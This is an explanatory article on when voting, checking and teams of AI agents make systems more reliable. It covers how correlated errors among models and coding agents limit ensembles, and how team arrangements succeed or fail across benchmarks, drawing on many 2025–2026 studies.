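The researchers gave the agents in this run a complete strategy and defined the steps in advance, so the agents didn't have to work out how to solve the puzzle. If the last move shifted the smallest disk, the agent had to make the only legal move that left that disk alone. Otherwise, it had to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise. A short computer program could follow the same strategy, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the puzzle to test whether language models can carry out a very long procedure, and it tests that well. But ordinary software is often the better tool when every step can be specified this precisely.

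The puzzle also makes votes easy to count, because each answer is a short list of numbers and ordinary code can tell whether two lists match. Code can compare invoice amounts in the same way, but not judgments about whether a late delivery justifies withholding payment, which ten agents might express in ten different ways. If another model has to decide which answers agree, that model can make mistakes, and its error rate limits the reliability of the whole system. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a design for business tasks, tries to avoid this by dividing work into pieces for which several agents can produce comparable answers.

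In a smaller trial, Meyerson and colleagues relaxed some of these conditions. Agents split multiplication problems into simpler ones themselves, and other agents voted on the splits and the answers. As the researchers required more votes, the system improved until it solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. These results are encouraging, but multiplication still has exact answers and well-known ways to break it up.

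The right answer must also be the most likely one at every step, which is a harder condition to meet. When a wrong answer is more likely, extra votes make the system more consistently wrong. Suppose a model gets a particular step right 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%. If an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the right answer wins 23% of the time, and with a required lead of ten it wins less than 2% of the time.

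Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found steps like this in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of coloured pieces swap places along a row. They gave models the winning strategy, assigned each agent one step, and required an answer to lead by three votes. With OpenAI's o4-mini, this method failed on puzzles with more than 11 pieces of each colour, although a puzzle with 12 takes only 168 moves. The model made almost no mistakes on most steps but was wrong more than half the time on a few. Typically, it lost count of a long row of identical pieces and left one out. Such slips are less likely in the Towers of Hanoi, where each disk has its own number, so MAKER may have succeeded partly because of how the puzzle is written down. Pushkin and Abbé left out MAKER's rule for discarding suspect answers, but they doubt it would catch errors that a model makes confidently.

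Their solution was to have the model predict eight moves at a time from several starting points whenever its single-step answers disagreed, then take a vote on the overlapping predictions. This works because a step can be hard from one starting point and easy from another. In one puzzle, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right half the time when it started at that step, but got it right every time when it started two moves earlier. With this method, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 13 pieces of each colour, but used nearly five times as many tokens as with simple voting.

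Mistakes also spread when agents do practical work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined long tasks in software, computer use and science, and found that after one wrong step, the next step was 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. Agents recovered from their first mistake in only 30.5% of runs. This makes it more valuable to catch an error immediately, but a vote can do that only if it takes place before the agents act. For example, three agents can each propose a payment to a supplier and compare their proposals, but if each agent sends the money, the supplier is paid three times.

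Checking answers can take fewer model calls than voting if the designer has a good checker. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove that for some chains of n steps, any method that only collects repeated answers at each step needs on the order of n log n model calls. With a perfect checker, the agent can retry each step until the checker accepts, so the number of calls grows only in proportion to n. With 99% accuracy per step, a million steps would take about 1.01 million model calls and as many checks, compared with 4.1 million calls for voting.

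In one test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked through chains of 16 calculations on large numbers. Without checks, it completed 51 of 100 chains correctly. When it checked its work after every four steps and redid any group that failed, it completed 99 of 100 correctly, using the equivalent of about 25 model calls per chain instead of 16. A program made the checks easier by combining each group of four steps into one formula, which is possible for these calculations but not for most work.

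The researchers also built chains of 16 mathematics problems in which each answer fed into the next problem, a less regular task than moving disks. GPT-6 Astra solved 65 of 70 chains in a single call, and all 70 when it handled one problem at a time and had each answer checked. The steps were again fixed in advance, and the difference is only five chains, but the result suggests that dividing and checking work can help even a model that is already good at the whole task.

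Several weak checks can also support each other if they overlap. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik model this with mathematics from error-correcting codes, which let a receiver reconstruct a damaged message. Suppose a test of steps 1, 2 and 3 of a proof fails, and other agents have already confirmed steps 1 and 2. The error must then be in step 3, even if the agent assigned to that step never answered. In their model, agents and tests can fail to respond, and messages can get lost. The network can still settle nearly every claim if such failures are rare enough and the checks overlap in the right way. But the model assumes that any answer that arrives is correct, so it doesn't cover software tests that all pass although the code is wrong.

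## Do AI components fail independently of one another?

Voting among three invoice readers works as well as the formula predicts only if the readers make mistakes independently. Knight and Leveson tested the same assumption for N-version programming in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. With this method, several programmers separately write their own versions of a program, a computer runs all the versions, and a majority vote decides the output. Its supporters assumed that people who work separately make unrelated mistakes.

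Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system from the same specification. Each program took a set of radar echoes, checked fifteen conditions (such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size), and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with a reference program's.

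Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. The expected number would have been 127 if failures were independent, according to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* Three or more programs failed together on 704 inputs, although their individual failure rates imply that this should happen on less than one input in the million. On two of those 704 inputs, eight programs failed at once.

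One shared mistake was in the test for whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle between the other two points, as seen from any one of them, is either 0 degrees (same direction) or 180 degrees (opposite directions). More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

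About half of the faults in the experiment involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that programs shared faults because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. Testing may also catch individual slips more easily than common misconceptions, leaving mostly shared faults. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, because an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities.

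Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated from the same data that majority voting among three programs still made failures about 19 times rarer, on average, than with a single program. If the programs had failed independently, failures would have been about 640 times rarer. Littlewood and his colleagues also warn that the gain is hard to predict. In another experiment, with 20 programs, voting made failures between 2 and 64 times rarer, depending on the conditions, and it helped least where the single programs were most reliable.

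### The same experiment with coding agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to AI agents. They used 23 models in five coding tools, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and had each model write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. On a million random inputs, 27 of these programs never failed and the worst failed 10,469 times. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

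Changing the programming language or the company behind the agent often did not change which inputs the program failed on. The 21 programs that failed at least once form 210 pairs, and in 121 of them both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Most of the joint failures came from two conditions about whether three points fit inside a circle. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The two circles differ when the points form a triangle with an angle of more than 90 degrees. The smallest circle then has the longest side as its diameter, and the third point lies inside it. The circle through all three points is larger, so these programs sometimes concluded the points did not fit when they did.

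Ron and colleagues trace the shared faults to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The circle conditions seem to be hard, since their meaning is clear but programmers got the geometry wrong. Two other conditions are ambiguous because they involve an angle that a programmer can measure on either side of the point. The programs compare numbers with limited precision, so the two methods give different results in borderline cases.

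The researchers also formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs and took a majority vote in each. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. 11,844 of the groups (68%) had no failures, compared with 56% of single programs. The worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 times for the worst single program.

The published totals are almost exactly what one would expect if 18 of the 48 programs shared a mistake that made them fail on the same 419 inputs. If so, that mistake accounts for about 157 of an average program's 387 failures. Voting among three programs protected well against a single bad program, removing nearly all of the other 230 failures, but it reduced failures from the shared mistake only from 157 to 131. The vote goes wrong on those 419 inputs whenever at least two of the three programs contain the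 mistake. This happens in 31% of groups, only slightly less than the 38% of single programs that contain it.

### How many independent components is a group worth?

When components give numbers and a system averages them, one formula shows how much their correlation costs. Suppose each of n answers has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two answers have correlation r. The variance of the average's error is then

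σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent answers would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number, the number of independent components that would perform as well as the correlated group:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The effective number of answers is n when r is 0 and 1 when r is 1. For values of r in between, it cannot exceed 1/r, however many components a designer adds.

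| Correlation r | 3 components | 10 components | 30 components | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.591 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.65 | 1.7 |
| 0.906 | 1.07 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The last two correlations come from Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate, such as how much coffee the visitors to a conference drink. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an answer that was 100 times too high had an error of 2. The errors in answers from two different models had a correlation of 0.591, and 30 answers with that correlation are worth about 1.65 independent ones. For two answers from the same model, the correlation was 0.906, which makes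 30 answers worth 1.10 independent ones.

Averaging 30 answers from one model reduced its typical error by only 1.7%. The answers varied independently of one another, but around the wrong value. If the true figure is one million and a model's answers scatter around 100 million, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of 100 million. If the answers had scattered around the true value, averaging would have cut the error by 74% to 79%.

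The result depends on the task. On 15 questions about the number of objects in a container, averaging reduced the error of one model, gpt-oss-20b, by 22%, because its answers were more spread out and their average was less biased. MAKER, the system that completed a million steps, could use repeated answers from one model because that model was usually right at each step. The models in the Fermi study were fairly small, with at most 72 billion parameters, and ran with extended reasoning switched off, so the correlations may differ for the strongest current models.

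Votes on yes-or-no questions have a limit of the same kind. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, assume that each model's success depends partly on luck of its own and partly on a difficulty that all the models share. If every model has accuracy α, and ρ measures how much the shared difficulty matters, from 0 to 1, then even an endless supply of models leaves an error rate of

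Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the function that gives the area under a bell curve to the left of a point. For models that are 80% accurate, the error rate levels off at about 12% if ρ is 0.5 and at 17% if ρ is 0.8, compared with 20% for a single model.

### When every component is wrong

Many systems choose among their member models' answers. A router sends each question to the model that seems most suitable, a vote picks the most common answer, and a cascade tries a cheap model first and turns to a stronger one if the cheap one seems unsure. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that none of these systems can choose a correct answer when every member is wrong. Their accuracy therefore cannot exceed one minus the all-wrong rate, the share of questions that every member gets wrong.

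Pairwise correlations alone do not determine this rate. Chen proves this with a three-model example that can be reduced to two groups, each answering four equally common questions.

| Question | Wrong models in group A | Wrong models in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 and 3 | 3 |

In both groups, each model is wrong on half the questions and each pair is wrong together on a quarter of them, as independence would predict, so the correlation between any two models' errors is zero. But group A has an all-wrong rate of zero and a ceiling of 100%, while group B has an all-wrong rate of 25% and a ceiling of 75%.

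A high ceiling also does not guarantee that a vote will do well. If these are yes-or-no questions, the majority in group A is right only on question 1, while the majority in group B is right on three of the four, the most that any selection rule could get right for that group.

Chen measured the all-wrong rate for 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from small open models to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500, or 5.2%. A statistical model that Chen fitted to the overlap in errors between pairs of models predicted only about 2%. It seems to have missed a small core of problems that every model gets wrong. Its predictions matched the measurements for groups of two, but the gap widened as the groups grew, so pairwise correlations become a worse guide as a designer adds models.

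Seventeen problems are too few to estimate precisely how often every model is wrong. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 3.0% to 8.1%, and the measured rate could plausibly be 1.7 to 3.4 times the predicted one. Chen also left out models that come only in a long-reasoning version, which might have solved some of the 17 problems. In a smaller test on hard programming problems, all 18 models failed the same 5 of 63 problems, again more than predicted from the overlap between pairs of models.

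The format of the questions also affects how often all the models fail together. For each of 130 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, at least one of 52 models chose the right answer. When Chen removed the options and asked 18 models to answer in their own words, all 18 were wrong on 10 of 79 questions. With four options and dozens of models, at least one model will often pick the right option by luck. Lucky answers raise the highest accuracy the system could reach by choosing among the models' answers, but they give it no way to tell which model to trust.

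Even where the ceiling leaves room for improvement, it is hard to reach. The ceiling on MATH-500 was 94.8%, so a perfect selector would have gained 11 percentage points over the best single model, which solved 83.6% of the problems. On a mixture of easier tests, for which Chen had kept the wording of the questions, four routers chose among 15 models. The best router achieved 9% of the possible gain, and two did worse than always using the best model. The wording of a question is evidently little help in predicting which model will be right when the strong ones disagree.

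In a test on Colombian law, a majority vote also missed many answers that individual models got right. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. The majority vote was right on 84.3%, well below the 90.5% scored by the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

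Manrique and colleagues attribute this to shared errors. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, on average. The 15 models averaged about 75% accuracy. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time and would easily have beaten Gemini. But the models' accuracy also ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%, and the vote counted them all equally. The vote still did better than 11 of the 15.

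### Systems that build new answers

The ceiling applies only to systems that output one of their members' answers. Suppose one invoice reader gets the amount right and the due date wrong, while another gets the date right and the amount wrong. Both records are wrong, so a system that picks one will be wrong too. A program that combines the first reader's amount with the second's date produces a correct record.

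Voting on the parts of an answer has the same effect. MAKER voted on every step, so its final sequence of moves did not have to match any one agent's solution to the whole puzzle. The ceiling still applies to each part, since a vote on the amount cannot succeed if every reader has the amount wrong. But the readers may be wrong about different parts on different invoices. An average can also be right when every model is wrong. If one model estimates a quantity at 10 and another at 1,000, and the true value is 100, both are wrong by a factor of ten, but averaging their exponents (10¹ and 10³) gives 10², which is exactly right. This works only if the errors are in opposite directions. In the Fermi study, all 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, so their errors were often in the same direction.

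### What makes errors shared

Components can fail together even if their developers have nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one invoice in 100 is badly smudged, and each of two readers misreads half of the smudged invoices and none of the clean ones. Each reader then errs on 0.5% of all invoices. Independence would predict a joint error on one invoice in 40,000. In fact, both readers err on a quarter of the smudged invoices, which is one invoice in 400. In general, the chance that both fail is

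p₁p₂ + c

where p₁ and p₂ are the two readers' average error rates and c is the covariance of their chances of failing across different inputs. The covariance is positive if the same invoices are hard for both readers. It can be negative if each finds easy what the other finds hard, and the pair then fails together less often than independence would predict. Eckhardt and Lee gave a theoretical argument against assuming independence in software in 1985, which Ron and colleagues cite.

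Missing information also affects every component at once. Several of the hardest questions in the Colombian test referred to a document that the models had not received or to a court ruling issued after they were trained. If a scanner cuts off the bottom of an invoice, adding more models to read it won't recover the total. Mistakes in a test can also look like shared errors. One of the legal questions had an answer option that gave two different percentages, and only one model answered the question correctly. Fortuna and Bertalanič checked for this in the Fermi problems and found possible errors in 5.5% of the reference answers, too few to explain most of the correlation.

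Models with a common origin tend to share more errors, but studies differ on how much more. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images. Their errors had a correlation of 0.67 between models of the same family and 0.53 between models of different families. By a measure based on all the correlations, the 17 models were equivalent to only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters, depending on the test. Some were variants of the same base model with different additional training, which may explain why family mattered so much. Chen found a smaller gap in correlation between same-provider and different-provider models, and Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear difference between families. A list of suppliers is therefore a poor guide to how many independent opinions a system has.

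Components can also fail together because they share instructions. In the Fermi study, some groups of agents received an older version of the prompt and others a revised one, so the members of each group shared the effect of their version. The prompt version accounted for up to 11% of the variation in errors for six of the models. In the invoice system, two readers from different vendors could make the same error if the company gave both the same misleading instruction about how suppliers write dates.

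### Which kinds of diversity help

Making one model's answers more random does little to reduce a team's error. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the sampling temperature, which controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words, the spread of the answers more than quadrupled, but the error of a team of ten agents changed by about 1% at most. Giving each agent a different template for breaking down the problem reduced error by 4.6%, but this reduction was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of prompt changes they had tested.

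Mixing different models works better, provided they are about equally good. For five models of similar accuracy, a mixed team had 6.6% less error than the average for teams that each used copies of one of the five. It was not clearly better than a team of copies of the best one. In calculated results for 4,928 possible mixtures drawn from all 15 models, none was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model.

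Chen's experiments on difficult multiple-choice questions had similar results. When three models were chosen regardless of quality, their vote scored on average 10 percentage points lower than the best of the three, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. In a separate test using models of similar accuracy, votes among three different models scored on average 2.7 points higher than votes among three answers from the best model. The different models' errors had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for repeated answers from the same model. On mathematics problems, the advantage of using different models was smaller and could have been due to chance.

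Another approach is to stop large families from dominating the vote. Five of Bugaud's 17 models belonged to one family, and on a few per cent of questions the majority outvoted the best model when it was right. Combining each family's answers into one before a vote between families raised accuracy on those questions by 18 to 26 percentage points. It also gave weak families equal weight, which lowered accuracy on easier questions. A version that gave more weight to the more accurate families raised overall accuracy from 86.7% to 87.2% on one test. It lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points on questions about text in images, because the largest family was the best at those.

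*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on which differences matter. Tieman and Markou collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them using file compression. If two answers have similar patterns of wording and structure, a compression program can store them together in less space than it needs to store them separately. To remove the effects of length and letter frequency, they repeated the comparison with the characters shuffled and kept only the difference that the shuffled text could not account for.

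Pairs of models that differed more on this measure chose the same wrong answer less often on all ten tests, none of which had supplied the prompts. The relationship was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22 after controlling for the models' accuracy and for differences in the meaning of their answers. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors when the compression measure was held fixed. In majority votes, groups of five models chosen for high diversity on this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. The tests had fixed answers and involved no tools, so it is unclear whether the measure would help in choosing agents for practical work.

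A designer can also choose components by counting the errors they share on the system's own task, and the most accurate one may not be the best addition. Suppose the company's present reader misreads 10 invoices in 1,000, and the company wants a second reader so that a clerk can examine every invoice on which the two disagree. One candidate also misreads 10, but 8 of them are the same invoices with the same wrong amounts. Another misreads 30 but shares only one error with the present reader. With the first candidate, the clerk would examine 4 invoices, including 2 of the 10 that the present reader misread. With the second, the clerk would examine 38, including 9 of those 10.

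## When do more agents improve results, and when do they make them worse?

The components in a vote work without seeing each other's answers, but agents in a team usually communicate. They divide a job, report what they find and build on each other's work, so one agent can correct another's mistake or adopt it. Communicating also takes time and computing that the agents could have used for the job.

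### Ways to arrange a team

*Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), a post on Google Research's blog, describes five common ways to arrange agents. Suppose 300 invoices need processing. A single agent processes them one by one and keeps everything in one memory. Three independent agents take 100 each and never communicate, and a program combines their results. With a central coordinator, one agent hands out the invoices, reviews the results and combines them. In a team of peers, the agents message each other directly and discuss doubtful cases until they agree. A hybrid team has a coordinator but also lets some of the workers talk to each other.

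The arrangements differ in how many pairs of agents exchange messages. Each pair's channel is another interface that can fail. The table counts the channels in a team of n agents, where n includes the coordinator if there is one.

| Arrangement | Channels | 4 agents | 10 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coordinator | n − 1 | 3 | 9 | 99 |
| Hybrid | between the two | 3 to 6 | 9 to 45 | 99 to 4,950 |
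| Peers | n(n − 1)/2 | 6 | 45 | 4,950 |

A tenth agent adds nine communication channels to a team of peers but only one to a team with a coordinator. But every result in a coordinated team passes through the coordinator, so a mistake by the coordinator can spoil the whole job.

### One agent or several on the same budget

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, preprint, December 2025) compared all five arrangements, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four sets of tasks, for a total of 180 configurations. The teams had three agents, plus a coordinator where the arrangement called for one. Earlier comparisons had often given teams and single agents different prompts, tools or amounts of computing, which made it hard to tell what caused a difference in results. This study kept all three the same, with an average budget of 4,800 tokens per attempt.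 Because a team's members shared that budget, a single agent could reason for longer than any one of them.

The average success rates varied greatly from task to task.

| Task | Single agent | Independent | Coordinator | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
| Office work (Workbench) | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
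| Crafting items in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |

Hybrid teams scored 60% on financial analysis and 35% on crafting. Teams did 3.5% worse than a single agent on average across all four tasks, but that average includes an 81% improvement and a 70% decline.

Financial questions split easily into parts. One agent can study a company's revenue while another studies its costs and a third compares it with its competitors. In the Minecraft task, each step uses up materials, which changes what the next step can be. Kim and colleagues rated the two tasks as almost equally complex, at 0.41 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, and concluded that whether more agents help depends on whether each step relies on the one before. The ratings are weak evidence for this because they partly reflect how badly teams had done on each task. Still, the contrast between the tasks suggests that a company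 could divide 300 unrelated invoices among several agents but should give a single disputed invoice to one agent, because each enquiry depends on the last reply.

The equal token budgets help explain the size of the losses. A single agent took about 7 turns per attempt, a team of peers 26, a coordinated team 28 and a hybrid team 44, so each turn in a team had to be much shorter. Kim and colleagues argue that keeping track of materials in the Minecraft task used up most of the budget and left too little for useful messages. A company that gave its team a larger budget might therefore lose less. Many companies want to know whether a team is worth paying more for, but the experiment doesn't show this because it only compared systems using the same amount of computing.

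### Do teams multiply errors?

Kim and Liu's post reported that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with a coordinator. The preprint defined error amplification as the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. Neither figure can be such a ratio, because single agents failed in about 53% of attempts, and even a team that failed every time would score only 1.9. Teams of independent agents failed in 63% of attempts, a ratio of about 1.2.

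In a revised version of their paper, Kim and colleagues distinguish two measures of error amplification. The task-level measure is the ratio of failure rates, which ranges from 1.1 to 1.3. The trace-level measure, based on the text that agents produce while they work, is 4.4 with a coordinator, 5.1 in hybrid teams, 7.8 among peers and 17.2 among independent agents. Many of the extra errors must therefore have been harmless, or have occurred in attempts that would have failed anyway. A designer who read 17.2 as the increase in failed jobs would greatly overestimate the danger.

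The ranking is more informative than the size of the numbers. A coordinator can compare the workers' results before combining them, and peers can challenge each other, but nobody checks the work of an independent agent. On average, teams whose members communicated made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents, while teams of independent agents made 4.6% more. Agents lost track of previously established facts in 8.3% of cases when they had a coordinator and in 24.1% when they worked independently.

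Communication also caused failures, such as misread messages and conflicts over who should do what. The rate of these failures was 1.8% in teams with a coordinator, 3.2% in teams of peers and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated rules for who talks to whom.

### The 45% rule

More agents rarely helped once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. A strong single agent leaves fewer failures for a team to correct, but the team still uses part of its budget to communicate.

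Kim and colleagues also tested this rule on SWE-bench Verified, a set of faults in real software, and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line jobs. These two task sets brought the study to 260 configurations. The rule correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task set (94%). However, each score came from only 20 tasks, so it could easily be off by 20 percentage points.

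The original four tasks fit the rule only loosely. On office work, single agents scored 63%, well above the threshold, yet agents working as peers still scored 3 or 4 points higher. On web research, single agents scored 32%, which left plenty of room for improvement, but adding a coordinator made almost no difference and independent agents did much worse.

The early preprint called its statistical model "the first universal equation for agentic systems". The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". With all six sets of tasks included, the model's cross-validated R² fell from 0.513 to 0.373, so it explains about 37% of the variation in success rates among configurations not used to fit it. It is better at ranking arrangements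 than at predicting their scores, and it picked the best arrangement for 87% of those configurations. It predicts success rates poorly for new kinds of task.

Several other claims also became weaker. Results from the same set of tasks tend to be similar, so 260 configurations on six sets provide much less evidence than 260 unrelated results would. The researchers therefore recalculated their p-values, which give the probability of seeing an effect at least this strong if none existed. The p-value for the claim that teams suffer most on tasks with many tools rose from 0.002 to 0.205, far above the usual limit of 0.05. The claim that errors spread more when there are many tools had already lost support when the researchers added the new tasks.

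The correction also affects the 45% rule. A single agent's score on a task still clearly predicts how well any arrangement will do (p = 0.004), but that would be true even if extra agents were equally useful everywhere. The term for extra agents helping less as the single agent's score rises has a p-value of 0.105. The best support for the rule is therefore its success in 15 of 16 new cases, and the exact figure of 45% deserves little weight.

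### How many agents are enough?

Kim and colleagues also varied the number of agents from one to nine with two of Google's models. Teams using Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, teams of peers did best with fewer agents, and coordinated teams gained little beyond five.

They also fitted a formula to the number of turns that a team of n agents takes:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

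The formula gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, compared with 7 for one. The paper concludes that, on a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning once a team has more than three or four members. This is hard to reconcile with its finding that one model did best with seven agents. The formula is also extrapolated from small teams. In the main experiments, a team of three peers and a team of one coordinator and three workers each had only three channels, so the results are weak evidence about teams with many channels.

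*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern for teams of agents that build web applications. Its title refers to Fred Brooks's book, which argues that adding programmers to a late software project makes it later. As the researchers added agents, the number of tokens used per agent fell until there were around eight agents and then rose, while total use kept growing. These figures measure token use, so they don't show that eight agents build the best application.

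Using weaker models for some agents to save money can make a team solve fewer tasks. On web research, a team of GPT-5 agents with a GPT-5 coordinator solved 34% of tasks. When Kim and colleagues replaced the workers with the much smaller GPT-5 nano, the team solved 19%, and when they replaced only the coordinator, it solved 21%. On average, seven mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams using the stronger model throughout, while mixed teams of peers scored 2 points higher.

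### How teams fail

Success rates don't show why a team of agents failed. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes in traces, the full records of what agents wrote and did during a run. Human experts studied 150 traces and drew up a list of 14 kinds of failure, called MAST. When several annotators labelled the same traces, their agreement was 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then used the list to label the rest of *MAD*, a dataset of 1,642 traces from seven frameworks for building agent teams.

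The 14 kinds fall into three groups, and Cemri and colleagues give the share of each among all the failures they found.

| Group | Share | Most common failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps, not knowing when to stop, ignoring the task's requirements |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.4% | Acting against one's own reasoning, drifting off the task, not asking for clarification |
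| Verification | 23.5% | Checking wrongly, checking too little, stopping too early |

These shares don't measure the harm done by adding agents, because the researchers did not run single agents on the same tasks for comparison. A single agent can also repeat steps or ignore instructions. Even the most common failure in the middle group, a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action, can occur with only one agent. That mismatch accounts for 13.2% of all failures. Only the rest of the group, about 19% of all failures, clearly arises between agents.

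The labels also depend on a language model's judgment. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for agent teams, several models judged the same failed runs and often disagreed about the kind of failure. Those judges were given only the final response and the correct answer, while Cemri and colleagues' model had more evidence because it was given the whole trace. *MAESTRO* also shows that teams often finish a failed run without producing any error message, which is why such labels are needed.

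Better design can prevent some of these failures without a better model. In two redesigns that Cemri and colleagues tested, success rates rose by 9.4 and 15.6 percentage points. In a separate example on the project's website, they replaced a redundant agent with one that filled a missing role and let the agents remember earlier steps. The agents' performance rose by 53% over the original design, with the same underlying model. So a poor result from one team of agents is weak evidence against such teams in general. But Cemri and colleagues concluded that many of the failures need more sophisticated solutions than the ones they tried.

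### Where teams have an advantage

In Kim and colleagues' study, using more agents helped most clearly in financial analysis, where even independent agents did much better than a single agent on the same budget. A team can also finish sooner if its agents work at the same time, which matters when, for example, 300 invoices are due by midnight.

Each agent in a team can also start with a fresh context, so the text it works from contains only what its part requires. A single agent on a long job accumulates old results, abandoned ideas and its own mistakes in its context. Restarting partway reduced errors in Zhao's long calculations, and MAKER used a fresh agent for every step.

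The drawback is that an agent with a fresh context has only the information in the handover. A short list of numbers can fully describe a position in the Towers of Hanoi, but a summary of a month's correspondence with a supplier might leave out the one sentence in which the supplier agreed to a discount. Fresh contexts therefore work best when a short description contains everything the next agent needs.

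Large teams of agents have completed substantial projects under suitable conditions. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described how sixteen agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can carry out. The compiler had about 100,000 lines and could build the Linux kernel for three types of processor. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost about $20,000. The agents had no coordinator and sent each other no messages. Each worked on its own copy of the code, marked its chosen task in a shared folder and merged its changes into the common version.

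In Carlini's project, sixteen agents building a compiler worked well in parallel while they had hundreds of separate tests to pass, because each could fix a different failure. When they tried to compile the Linux kernel, which is effectively one huge test, all sixteen hit the same fault and overwrote each other's repairs. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, handle most of the kernel's files while the new compiler handled a random selection. Different agents then hit different faults and could work in parallel again. Carlini did not try a single agent with the same budget, so the project shows that a large team can succeed, but not that it was the most efficient choice.

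### Do these findings apply to the models of late 2026?

Most of the evidence comes from older models. Cemri and colleagues studied models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, and the newest models in Kim and colleagues' main experiments are GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025.

Teams of agents may lose their advantage on familiar tasks as models improve. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (2025) repeated earlier comparisons with stronger models and found that the benefit of using several agents shrank. The teams also processed between 4 and 220 times as many input tokens as a single agent, which makes a small gain harder to justify. If the 45% rule holds even roughly, extra agents will stop being worthwhile on more of today's tasks with each new generation of models.

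Kim and colleagues also checked their findings on newer models, and the results were less clear-cut. They tested GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3.0 on web research. All three models were about a year old by December 2026.

| Model | Single agent | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 48% |

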